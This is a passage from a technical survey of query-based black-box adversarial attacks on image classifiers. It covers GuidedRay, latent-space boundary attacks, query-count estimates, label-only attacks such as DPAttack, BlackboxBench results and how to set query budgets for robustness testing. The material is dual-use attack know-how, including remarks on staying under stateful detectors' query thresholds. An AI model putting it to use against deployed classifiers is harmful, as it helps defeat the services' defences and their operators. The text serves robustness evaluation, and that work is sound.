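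GuidedRay generates many candidates by adding noise to the target picture, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It queries each candidate direction once, at the altered picture's ℓ2 distance from the original. If the model returns the target label, the attack measures the distance with a binary search and continues with RayS's search by sign flips. Otherwise it discards the candidate, although the ray may reach the target class at another distance.

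Varied candidate directions work better than similar ones. In 73% of trials on CIFAR-10, at least one of 200 directions close to the first one worked. With a set of very different directions, at least one worked in 98% of trials.

Yuan and colleagues compared targeted attacks with a budget of 5,000 queries, using ℓ∞ bounds of 0.03 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet. Bounce is a 2024 attack that estimates the normal to the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

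| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

RayS never succeeded in these targeted tests, although it succeeded on nearly every ImageNet picture in Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests. HopSkipJump, which unlike RayS starts from a picture of the target class, did fairly well. Giving RayS one direction from a target picture helped only modestly on CIFAR-100, so most of GuidedRay's advantage there comes from trying many directions.

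The first stage also uses most of the queries on ImageNet. With one target picture and a limit of 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42.0% of originals, and the search took 6,264 queries on average, including failures. With ten target pictures, it found one for 75.1%, and the average fell to 3,289 queries. A tester planning a targeted attack therefore benefits from collecting several pictures of the target class, which requires no queries except to confirm their labels.

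The paper also states that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of directions made from ImageNet target pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the measured success rates. If so, the attack should find a working direction within a few queries for most originals, and it didn't. The success rates are a better guide to what the attack can do.

A carefully chosen direction adds little when any wrong label counts as success. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS were almost equal, with success rates of 93.9% and 93.4% after 5,000 queries at a bound of 0.03.

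### Searching in a compressed space

HopSkipJump needs many samples because a picture has so many values. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the normal in a smaller space using an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder G turns the code back into a picture.

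The decoder's pictures are slightly blurred, which would count as an unwanted change. The attack avoids most of this by adding only the difference between two decoded pictures to the original x₀:

x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here z₀ = E(x₀) is the original's code and z is the altered code. If z equals z₀, the formula returns the original exactly. The attack adds random changes to the code, queries the model on the resulting pictures and combines the labels as HopSkipJump does. It then searches along a semicircle in the latent space from the current boundary point to z₀. No point on this curve is further from z₀ than the current point, so the search never increases the distance between the codes.

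For a single picture, adding the difference to the original gives the search no more dimensions than the latent code has, because the picture's code z₀ is fixed and only z can vary. Khine and colleagues say that it can double the number of dimensions, but that isn't true in this case. The formula is useful mainly because it cancels much of the decoder's error.

In their success rates, they count an attack as successful only if the altered picture also passes a test of visual similarity to the original. Their ℓ2 distances are easier to compare with other results. The table gives the average distance after a given number of queries, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet:

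| Model and attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, Latent Geometric Chords | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Vision transformer, CGBA | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Vision transformer, Latent Geometric Chords | 11.0 | 3.1 |

CGBA uses the same semicircular search on pixels. On the vision transformer, it started behind the latent search but ended well ahead, because a compressed code can't represent every small change that pixels can. The latent search is therefore most useful with a small query budget. In targeted attacks, the latent search was still ahead after 10,000 queries, with an average distance of 12.8 on ResNet-50, compared with 21.6 for HopSkipJump.

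The attacker needs a trained autoencoder, but it doesn't have to match the target's task. One trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on models that recognise places and faces. The targeted version starts by encoding a picture of the target class. If the decoded result has the wrong label, it corrects the encoding with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss. A decision-based attacker can't compute the target's gradient, so a tester who uses this step should take the gradient from a surrogate model and say so when reporting the results.

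## Estimating in advance how many queries are needed

To set a query budget before an attack, a tester can make a first estimate of how many queries it will need using only the number of input values d, the size of the perturbation bound and the distance to the decision boundary. This estimate treats the model as linear around the picture, so it can only give an order of magnitude.

### How closely a few random directions match the gradient

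Scale the gradient g to length 1 and draw a random direction u whose d entries come from a standard normal distribution. A score-based attacker measures the rate a at which the loss changes along u. Split u into a·g, the part along the gradient, and w, the part at right angles to it, whose squared length is about d. Averaging a·u over n directions gives

ĝ = [ (1/n) Σ a_i² ] · g + (1/n) Σ a_i · w_i

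The bracket is close to 1. The terms of the second sum point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to about n·d, and dividing by n² leaves d/n. The estimate therefore has a useful part of length 1 and an error of length √(d/n):

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + d/n) = √(n/(n + d))

For the three-input classifier with two directions, the formula gives 0.63. The lucky and unlucky pairs of directions tried earlier gave 0.94 and 0.36.

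Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so a gradient estimate from 50 directions has a cosine of about 0.014 with the true gradient, which is an angle of 89.2 degrees. The NES attack on that model used 25 opposite pairs of directions per step, so its estimates had a cosine of about 0.01.

Many attacks still rely on such averages. *AutoZOOM* (2018) adopted them in place of ZOO's one-by-one measurements. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a paper on attacking text-recognition software, states that using q directions requires 2q queries, independent of d. This is true of a single step, but the cosine falls as d grows, so the attack needs more steps.

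### Why weak steps add up

If an estimate has a small cosine c with the true gradient, a step of length s along the estimate moves the picture c·s along the gradient and nearly s sideways. Over T steps, the forward movements add up to T·c·s because they all point the same way. The sideways movements point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about √T·s. The cosine between the total movement and the gradient is then √(nT/(nT + d)), the same as for one estimate made from all nT directions.

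The median NES attack took 231 steps with 25 pairs of queries each, so it sampled 5,775 directions. On a linear loss, its total movement would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient. The real attack's cosine was lower because clipping every value to the ℓ∞ bound undid part of the earlier progress.

A small cosine can be enough because a picture has so many values. In the earlier example of 150,528 values, each with a coefficient of absolute size 0.001, an estimate from 5,000 directions gets only about 57% of the signs right. Moving every value by 0.03 according to those signs still lowers the margin by about 0.65. The correct signs would lower it by 4.5, and random signs would typically change it by 0.012.

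The same reasoning gives a query estimate for ℓ2 attacks. Let D be the shortest distance to the boundary and r = D/ε. A movement of length ε reaches a flat boundary if its cosine with the gradient is at least r, which takes

n ≈ d · r²/(1 − r²)

directions. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is about 1,500 directions when r is 0.1 and 50,000 when r is 0.5. A model trained to keep the boundary further away therefore costs an attacker far more queries, even if the attack still succeeds in the end.

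A tester who has the weights can measure D with a minimum-distance attack such as DDN. DDN's average distance on ImageNet was 0.362, so r is about 0.07 for an ℓ2 bound of 5. On Inception-v3, the formula gives about 1,400 directions, or 2,800 queries if each direction is paired with its opposite. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries at that bound when it succeeded. The comparison is loose, since the distance comes from a different test and Square Attack doesn't use random directions of this kind.

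### What the attacker loses by seeing only the label

At a point exactly on the boundary, the label of a nearby picture shows the sign of a but not its size. Suppose the attacker averages sign(a)·u instead of a·u. The useful part shrinks from the average of a², which is 1, to the average of |a|, which is √(2/π) or about 0.80. The error keeps its length of √(d/n), because the squared sign is always 1 and a² also averages 1. When n is much smaller than d,

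cosine ≈ √(2/π) · √(n/d)

To make up for the factor of 0.80, the attacker needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions. Each direction takes only one query, because the attacker already knows the margin at the boundary is zero. Estimating from opposite pairs of scores takes two queries per direction, so it needs more queries in total for an estimate of the same quality.

Published results agree with this calculation. Li, Xu and colleagues (*QEBA*, 2020) proved that the expected cosine on the boundary is a constant times √(n/d) for orthogonal directions and a sampling radius close to zero. The constant approaches √(2/π) as d grows. For 100 directions and 150,528 values, they estimated a cosine of around 0.02, and the formula above gives 0.021.

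The Sign-OPT attack provides a second check, because it replaced Opt's binary search for each direction with a single query. If a search takes ten queries, this should reduce the total by a factor of 10 ÷ 1.57, or about 6. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) reported 5 to 10 times fewer queries in *Sign-OPT*. They also tried computing a direction consistent with all the observed signs, instead of averaging, and this performed about the same.

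### Reaching the boundary and staying on it

The factor of 1.57 holds only on the boundary. Farther away, one of the two labels becomes rare, which is why HopSkipJump's binary search continues until the point is within about δ/√d of the boundary. The table extends the calculation to points off the boundary, assuming that the attacker subtracts the average answer from every answer, as HopSkipJump does.

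| Distance from the boundary, in units of δ/√d | Share of the rarer label | Directions needed, relative to exact score readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.57 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 69 |

For 150,528 values, three units are less than 1% of the sampling radius. With a larger radius, the starting point's position would matter less, but the boundary must also be nearly flat across the sampled region. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the error from curvature that grows with δ²d², so they make δ proportional to 1/d. The attacker can meet both conditions with fairly few extra queries, because each one added to the binary search halves the distance to the boundary.

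The flat-boundary calculation also covers a whole attack. Let R be the current distance from the original picture and S = R² − D². The attacker takes a step of the best length along an estimate with a small cosine c, then returns to the boundary by moving towards the original. This lowers S by about c²S²/D². Adding up such steps from a distant start until R equals ε gives a total of

n ≈ 1.57 · d · r²/(1 − r²)

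directions, exactly 1.57 times the number for a score-based attack. The binary searches add only a little to this total.

If label-only attacks need many more queries than this in practice, most of the difference must come from following a curved boundary. An estimate made at one point becomes unreliable a short distance away, so the attacker has to take shorter steps and make more estimates. This would explain why, as Li and colleagues remark, estimating the gradient uses most of the queries. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of curvature separately, so this remains an inference.

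HopSkipJump's results also show how rough the formula is. While R is much larger than D, five times as many queries should shrink R by a factor of about 2.2. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on an ImageNet ResNet, the median distance fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 2.30 after 5,000, a factor of 4.2. The first 1,000 queries cover only about five steps, so the attack probably uses those queries inefficiently.

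### What the general theory guarantees

Research on derivative-free optimisation, which minimises functions using only their values, also finds that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to d. Chen and colleagues cite work by John Duchi and others on convex functions, which have no false minima, showing that replacing gradients with pairs of function values slows convergence by a factor of up to √d. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of steps, an algorithm may need d times as many steps to reach the same error. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better on the hardest convex functions. A classifier's loss is not convex and may be much easier to minimise than the worst case, so these bounds don't set a minimum number of queries for attacks on real pictures.

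Convergence proofs for particular attacks give upper bounds on the number of steps needed. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search on a smooth function reaches a point with a small gradient, at a rate that depends on how well its updates line up with the gradient. For purely random directions, this again makes the number of steps proportional to d. The proof doesn't directly cover the square-shaped updates that Square Attack uses. Cheng and colleagues' bound for Sign-OPT is more pessimistic, because one of its terms stays constant only if the number of directions per step grows with d². The attack doesn't necessarily need that many, and it typically uses 200.

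Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many label queries an attacker needs to attack a whole distribution of inputs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After at most q queries, it must commit to one function that maps every possible input to a perturbed version within the bound. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker's function, for at least 99% of training sets, causes at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow.

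Their lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let P be the largest share of possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds, and κ the allowed probability of failure. Then 2^q · P must be at least 1 − κ, so

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ)/P )

If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of entropy, because P is small when training can produce many different decision boundaries.

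They apply the bound to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. To cause close to the maximum number of errors, an attacker needs at least on the order of m queries, where m is the size of the training set. Each part of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so an attacker who learns one part learns almost nothing about the rest. On the same data, a classifier with a straight boundary might need only two binary searches, however large m is.

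The second example is a quadratic network, a small network that squares its internal values, used here to tell apart two spheres with the same centre. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this for a simpler case, in which the classifier's errors fill one randomly placed cap of a sphere, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, so they expect an attack to be possible with on the order of d² queries.

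These results don't predict the number of queries for one picture. An attacker who only wants to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier on a single input can ignore most of the boundary and search close to that input, whatever the size of m. The attacks in earlier sections also keep querying until they succeed on a particular picture, while Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must finish querying before it chooses changes for all inputs. They call attacking a single given point a valid question, but they don't study it.

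*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) counts queries in terms of the number of points attacked, but it requires a perfect attacker, one that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. It also shows that, for some simple classes of model, no finite number of queries is enough for a tester to certify that a model is robust. Practical attacks need fewer queries because they are allowed to miss adversarial examples that exist.

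### Why practical attacks beat blind guessing

An attacker could simply guess signs at random until one guess lines up with the gradient. Liu and colleagues, who introduced DPAttack, proved that

m ≥ ln(1/p) · e^(C·d·ζ²)

guesses are enough to reach a cosine of ζ with a failure probability of at most p, where C is a constant no smaller than 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, a cosine of 0.1, even odds and C = 1, this gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses.

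That number is sufficient but probably much higher than the minimum, because the proof loses a factor of one half in the exponent. If many values contribute to the gradient, the cosine of a random guess closely follows a normal distribution, and about 5 × 10⁷ guesses give even odds. That is still far too many for a real attack, and for an ImageNet picture the corresponding number has more than 300 digits.

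Averaging needs far fewer queries than blind guessing because it combines the information from every guess instead of keeping only the best one. By the formulas above, a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 takes about 31 directions with scores, or 49 with labels at the boundary. RayS also avoids starting afresh by keeping the best direction so far and flipping only part of it.

For this kind of search, Liu and colleagues' second theorem gives a lower bound on how well the final direction matches the gradient's signs, provided that the search picks nearly the best block of signs in each round. The bound depends heavily on this assumption, and the theorem doesn't give a number of queries.

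Attackers can reduce the number of queries further by searching a smaller space, because neighbouring pixels often have similar effects. Li and colleagues drew random changes from a space with one-sixteenth as many dimensions, for example by enlarging small noise images. They report that the part of the gradient inside such a space can be half as long as the whole gradient. By their theorem, this doubles the cosine between the estimated and true gradients from about 0.02 to 0.04 for 100 directions, although they give the second figure as 0.06. Doubling the cosine should save three-quarters of the queries.

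The measured saving was smaller. In targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, the three versions reached a set level of similarity to the original in 74% to 76% of cases after 10,000 queries, compared with 50% for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump reached 84% after 20,000 queries, so the smaller space saved somewhat less than half the queries. A randomly chosen space of the same size would save no queries, because it would contain too little of the gradient.

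Second, an attack can succeed with many wrong signs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by giving a one-step attack the correct signs for some values and random signs for the rest. Liu and colleagues cite similar findings from the SignHunter work, where using the correct signs for the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the coefficients followed a normal distribution, the top 20% would account for about 44% of the largest possible fall in the margin, and the effects of the random signs on the rest would cancel out on average.

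The two properties don't always go together. Liu and colleagues found that, among the 2% of values with the largest gradients, the sign changed at almost every value in convolutional networks and about every two values in vision transformers. A search over large patches can't get all these signs right.

This limits what their last theorem can explain. It compares how many rounds it takes to find all the gradient's signs by repeatedly halving the picture, as RayS does, with how many it takes by flipping whole runs of equal signs. For a block containing just one of the picture's 150,528 values, halving takes about 17 rounds, while under the theorem one round is enough if only one run overlaps the block. But one run can overlap several blocks with opposite signs, and then no single flip corrects them all. DPAttack's search is therefore fast partly because it leaves many signs wrong.

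## Setting a query budget and comparing results

The flat-boundary formulas give only an order of magnitude, so a tester choosing a query budget also needs measured counts. These counts depend on the network, the perturbation bound, and the attacker's goal and access to the model, and most papers change several of these at once. Ilyas and colleagues ran one of the few tests that varied the access while keeping the other three fixed.

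### One network, three kinds of access

They attacked Inception-v3 with random ImageNet pictures, a random target class for each picture and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05.

| What the model returned | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

At ten queries a second, the median attack takes 19 minutes if the attacker sees all the scores, 83 minutes if they see only the top score, and 75 hours if they see only the label.

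With all scores, the attack is NES. With only the top score, it starts from a picture of the target class and tries to keep that label throughout. At first it lets every value differ from the original by up to 0.5, and then it tightens this limit round by round until it reaches 0.05:

1. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score with 50 queries.
2. Take a step that raises this score, and clip the result to the current limit. If the target label disappears, try a smaller step.
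3. Tighten the limit by 0.001. If even the smallest step lost the label, loosen the limit instead and tighten it by half as much from then on.

Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 450 rounds at this rate. Each round uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient and at least one to check the label, so the total is at least 22,950 queries even if every step works. Part of the fourfold increase over NES therefore comes from this slow schedule, not only from the missing scores.

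When the classifier returns only a label, the attack replaces the score with a measure of how stable that label is. It makes 50 copies of the picture, changes every value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and queries them all. The share of copies that keep the target label serves as the score. The rest of the attack is unchanged, but each gradient estimate uses 50 scores, and each score now takes 50 queries, so one estimate takes 2,500. Multiplying the top-score attack's median query count by 50 gives about 2.5 million, close to the measured 2.7 million.

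Almost all of the increase from 49,624 to 2.7 million therefore comes from one design choice. On a flat boundary, labels require only about 1.57 times as many directions as exact scores, so the algorithms had a lot of room to improve. The three counts are for algorithms from 2018, and later label-only attacks work quite differently.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with older label-only attacks on ResNet-50. They used the same ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, but tested untargeted attacks on 200 images. The table shows each attack's success rate at three query budgets.

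| Attack | 50 queries | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| TtBA | 0% | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |

This version of DPAttack uses its first queries to choose a block size for each picture. A version with one fixed block size succeeded on 37% of pictures within ten queries. Liu and colleagues chose that size because it gave the best results across their budgets, and the ten queries don't include the work of finding it.

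The drop from 2.7 million queries in 2018 to 500 here can't be attributed to better label-only attacks alone, because the two studies also differ in network, goal and pictures. The network matters least of these, since DPAttack also fooled Inception-v3 on 87% of pictures within 500 queries, and ADBA did so on 85%.

Whether an attack is targeted matters much more. GuidedRay succeeded far less often in targeted attacks on ImageNet than in untargeted ones, even though the targeted attacks had a much looser bound. Liu and colleagues tested no targeted attacks, explaining that the regions belonging to one chosen label are narrower and have more sharply curved boundaries, and that DPAttack's starting direction contains no information about where the target class lies. None of these tests repeats the targeted label-only test of 2018 with a newer attack, so it remains unclear how many queries such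 an attack now needs at a bound of 0.05.

Papers on defences still give much higher query counts for label-only attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* gives dozens of queries for score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* gives tens of thousands, which fits the older attacks used to test its detector, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Such figures also fit targeted attacks, but they are out of date for untargeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet model, where the median was 39 queries for DPAttack and 102 for ADBA. An operator who raises an alarm only after 1,000 similar queries would miss nearly all of these untargeted attacks.

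Adversarial training makes a bigger difference than the choice between the best attacks. Liu and colleagues also attacked a WideResNet-50 trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 brightness steps, or 0.031. Within 1,000 queries at a bound of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of pictures, ADBA on 45.0%, RayS on 44.5% and HopSkipJump on 10.5%. DPAttack reached 97.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same budget and bound. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, success rates were lower still for DPAttack (21.0%), RayS (20.5%) and ADBA (20.0%).

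On the hardened ImageNet model, DPAttack beat ADBA by seven images out of 200, which could be chance. The perturbation bound had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.03, close to the bound used in training, to 0.10 increased DPAttack's success rate on that model from 27.0% to 86.5%.

### What averages and medians leave out

Liu and colleagues also tested BouT, a version of the Bounce attack. With a budget of 1,000 queries, BouT used a median of 8 queries, compared with 36 for DPAttack, but it fooled the model on only 22% of the pictures, while DPAttack fooled it on 97.5%.

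Like the averages, these medians cover only successful attacks, so BouT's median leaves out the 156 of 200 pictures on which it failed. BouT needed no more than about 8 queries for half of its 44 successes, probably because those pictures lay very close to the decision boundary.

Taking the median over all the pictures, and counting each failure as needing more queries than the budget, avoids this problem. This median is the number of queries at which the success rate passes 50%. In the ResNet-50 test, DPAttack passed 50% between 20 and 50 queries, ADBA just above 100, RayS at about 200 and TtBA between 1,000 and 3,000. HopSkipJump and BouT did not reach 50% within 5,000 queries.

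Someone who pays for queries may care more about the average cost of one adversarial example, including the queries spent on failures. If every failed attack uses up the whole budget Q, this is

cost per success = A + Q · (1 − s)/s

where A is the average count over successful attacks and s is the success rate. At a budget of 1,000, BouT averaged 184 queries per success, so its full cost is 184 + 1,000 × 0.78/0.22, or about 3,730 queries. DPAttack averaged 131 queries, and its full cost is about 157.

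Zheng and colleagues use a simpler ratio, A/s, to judge how hard a model is to attack. This assumes that a failed attack uses as many queries as an average successful one. Failed attacks usually use far more, so the ratio can reverse a ranking. With Liu and colleagues' figures for 1,000 queries, the ratio is 836 for BouT and 1,274 for TtBA, so BouT appears to need fewer queries. When failed attacks are counted in full, BouT needs about 3,730 queries per success and TtBA about 2,490.

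Each of these measures applies to only one query budget, and the best attack can change with the budget. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, HopSkipJump succeeded on 27.0% of images within 50 queries and ADBA on 10.0%. Within 500 queries, HopSkipJump reached 46.5% and ADBA 93.0%. A tester should therefore plot each attack's success rate against the query budget to show where the curves cross and level off.

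One long run is usually enough to draw the whole curve, if the tester records the query at which each picture first became an adversarial example within the bound. Some attacks need a separate run for each budget because they adapt to it. Square Attack, for example, shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the budget, so the first 500 queries of a 10,000-query run may do worse than a run planned for 500. BouT's success rate fell from 25.5% at 500 queries to 22.0% at 1,000. The rate can't fall within a single run, so the drop must be due to different settings or chance.

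### How far published counts can be trusted

The number of test images limits how precisely a success rate can be measured. If the true rate is s and the test uses N random images, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N). At a rate of 50%, this is 3.5 percentage points for 200 images and 1.6 for 1,000. With 200 images, a gap of a few points between two attacks could easily be due to chance, though testing both on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

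Comparing against a badly tuned competing attack causes a larger error. In ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues found that after 5,000 queries HopSkipJump had produced adversarial images within a distance of 5 from the original for only 10% of pictures. In the original HopSkipJump paper's test on an ImageNet ResNet, the median distance after the same number of queries was 2.30, so more than half of the pictures were well within a distance of 5.

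The settings may explain the difference. HopSkipJump normally takes 100 samples in its first step, so it can't succeed with a budget below 100. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for batch sizes that suit small budgets, and very small batches may weaken the attack when it can use thousands of queries. Whatever the cause, HopSkipJump's 21% in their ℓ∞ comparison probably understates what it can do.

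The ratio between two attacks' query counts may carry over from one study to another better than the counts themselves. On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues report medians of 263 queries for RayS and 102 for ADBA, much lower than those in Wang and colleagues' older test at the same bound, perhaps because the pictures or the network's weights were different. Yet RayS needed about 2.6 times as many queries as ADBA in Liu and colleagues' test, and about 2.6 times as many as ADBA-md in Wang and colleagues'. A tester can therefore run a well-known attack alongside a new one. If the well-known attack's count differs from its published figure, the new attack's count probably needs a similar correction.

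### BlackboxBench

A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems by running every attack on the same models and images. BlackboxBench, from Zheng and colleagues, implements 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks in one code base. Each of its 14,950 evaluations covers one attack on one target model in one setting. Only 1,618 of these use attacks that query the target. The rest use transfer attacks, which need many more tests because their results also depend on the surrogate model.

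The query attacks are tested on six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, including five adversarially trained ones. The perturbation bounds are 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm and 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The budget for untargeted attacks is 10,000 queries. For targeted attacks it is 100,000, because most of them didn't produce a single adversarial example with 10,000.

The rankings depend on whether the attacker has a surrogate model:

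| Access | Best overall | Best without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | MCG, with P-RGF close behind | Square Attack among random searches, SignHunter among gradient estimators |
| Labels | CISA | RayS among random searches |

CISA, like MCG and P-RGF, uses a surrogate to guide its queries. It had the highest success rate and the lowest average query count in all four combinations of goal and norm. The last column is more useful to a tester who has no surrogate.

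The benchmark covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so its label-only ranking omits the newer ADBA, GuidedRay and DPAttack and is no longer current. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks in both norms, including attacks designed for only one. A poor result in the other norm is weak evidence that such an attack is ineffective.

Zheng and colleagues repeated some tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, to check whether the choice of images matters. The success rates and average query counts barely changed, and the attacks' ranking stayed the same. However, query counts varied widely between individual images. Some images were hard for every attack, and in the plotted examples, these lay far from the decision boundary.

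### What raises or lowers the count

Targeted attacks needed more queries than untargeted ones and still succeeded less often. BlackboxBench allows targeted attacks ten times as many queries, which is a reasonable starting point for a tester with no better information.

Zheng and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ bound for score-based attacks. With a bound of 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. With a bound of 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack succeeded on 100%. Differences between attacks therefore almost disappear when the bound is very loose, so a test comparing them should use a bound at which some of them still fail.

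Bounds on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are rarely equally loose. On a 224 by 224 picture, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 11.6, nearly four times BlackboxBench's ℓ2 bound of 3. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of pictures at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 19.4, but on only 44.5% at an ℓ2 bound of 5. The tighter bound probably explains much of this drop, although DPAttack was also designed for the ℓ∞ norm.

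**The size of the picture.** Attacks on smaller versions of the same ImageNet pictures succeeded less often. This seems to conflict with the rule that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of values d. But that rule assumes a fixed ℓ2 length, and under an ℓ∞ bound ε the allowed length is ε√d, which grows with the picture. Putting this length into the earlier formula gives

n ≈ D²/ε²

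when the ℓ2 distance D to the boundary is much shorter than ε√d. The number of values then cancels out. With DDN's average ImageNet distance of 0.362 and a bound of 0.05, the formula gives about 52 directions with scores, or about 82 with labels at the boundary. Square Attack averaged between 31 and 197 queries on three ordinary networks at this bound, and DPAttack averaged 180 on ResNet-50. The agreement is rough, since neither attack averages random directions, but the formula does give the right order of magnitude. It also implies that doubling the distance to the boundary takes four times as many queries.

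By Zheng and colleagues' ratio, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were usually harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries, but their evidence is plots around only three pictures. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Within 500 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 92% of pictures for ResNet-50, 84.5% for ViT-B/32, 68% for ConvNeXt-Base and 62% for the transformer DeiT-B. A tester should therefore check a query budget before reusing it on another network.

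In BlackboxBench's targeted tests on ImageNet, adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate, but the attacks that succeeded took about as many queries as on the ordinary ResNet-50. These query counts alone don't show how hard the adversarially trained model is to attack, because they leave out failed attacks, and the successes may mostly come from pictures that are still near the boundary. A defence that adds random noise to every input raised the number of queries but reduced the success rate only slightly.

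In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues report that targeted RayS attacks at a bound of 0.03 succeeded on more than 70% of pictures under every defence. This result needs caution, because in Yuan and colleagues' test RayS never reached the target label on ImageNet, even at a bound of 0.2. BlackboxBench allowed twenty times as many queries, and its version of RayS may start from a picture of the target class. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but that is a guess.

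### Choosing a budget

When a service limits the number of requests, that limit is the natural budget. Otherwise, the tester can start from a published query count for similar conditions and double it until the success rate stops rising. On ResNet-50, raising DPAttack's budget from 1,000 to 5,000 queries increased its success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. On a large CLIP model, which classifies pictures by matching them with text, the success rate rose from 78.5% at 1,000 queries to 92.5% at 6,000 and 98% at 15,000, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 would have mistaken many vulnerable pictures for robust ones.

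The table gives starting points. The tests use different images, and often different networks and bounds, so the gaps between rows don't measure the effect of access alone. The white-box figures are for computation on the tester's own copy of the model, which AttackBench limits to 2,000 passes. The other figures are for queries to the target.

| Access and goal | Count per picture | Success rate | Attack, conditions and source |
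|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, untargeted | 100 gradients | at least 99.4% | DDN; ImageNet; smallest ℓ2 change, no fixed bound; Rony and colleagues |
| White-box, one target class | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | depends on the bound | APGD; a chosen setting, not a measured count; Croce and Hein |
| All scores, untargeted | median 11, average 73 | 100% | Square Attack; ResNet-50; ℓ∞ 0.05; budget 10,000; Andriushchenko and colleagues |
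| All scores, targeted | median 11,550 | 99.2% | NES; Inception-v3; ℓ∞ 0.05; Ilyas and colleagues |
| Top score only, targeted | median 49,624 | 93.6% | NES from a target picture; Inception-v3; ℓ∞ 0.05; Ilyas and colleagues |
| Label only, untargeted | median 39, average 180 | 100% | DPAttack; ResNet-50; ℓ∞ 0.05; budget 5,000; Liu and colleagues |
| Label only, untargeted, hardened model | median 90, average 191 | 48.5% | DPAttack; adversarially trained WideResNet-50; ℓ∞ 0.05; budget 1,000; Liu and colleagues |
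| Label only, targeted, in 2018 | median 2.7 million | 90% | NES with noisy copies; Inception-v3; ℓ∞ 0.05; Ilyas and colleagues |
| Label only, targeted, in 2026 | at most 5,000 | 40.2% | GuidedRay; ImageNet; ℓ∞ 0.2; Yuan and colleagues |

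## When a query attack succeeds where a gradient attack fails

A white-box attacker can run any query attack on a private copy of the model, so no query attack should do better than the best white-box attack. When a query attack beats the gradient attacks in a test, those gradient attacks were too weak, and the robust accuracy they measured is too high.

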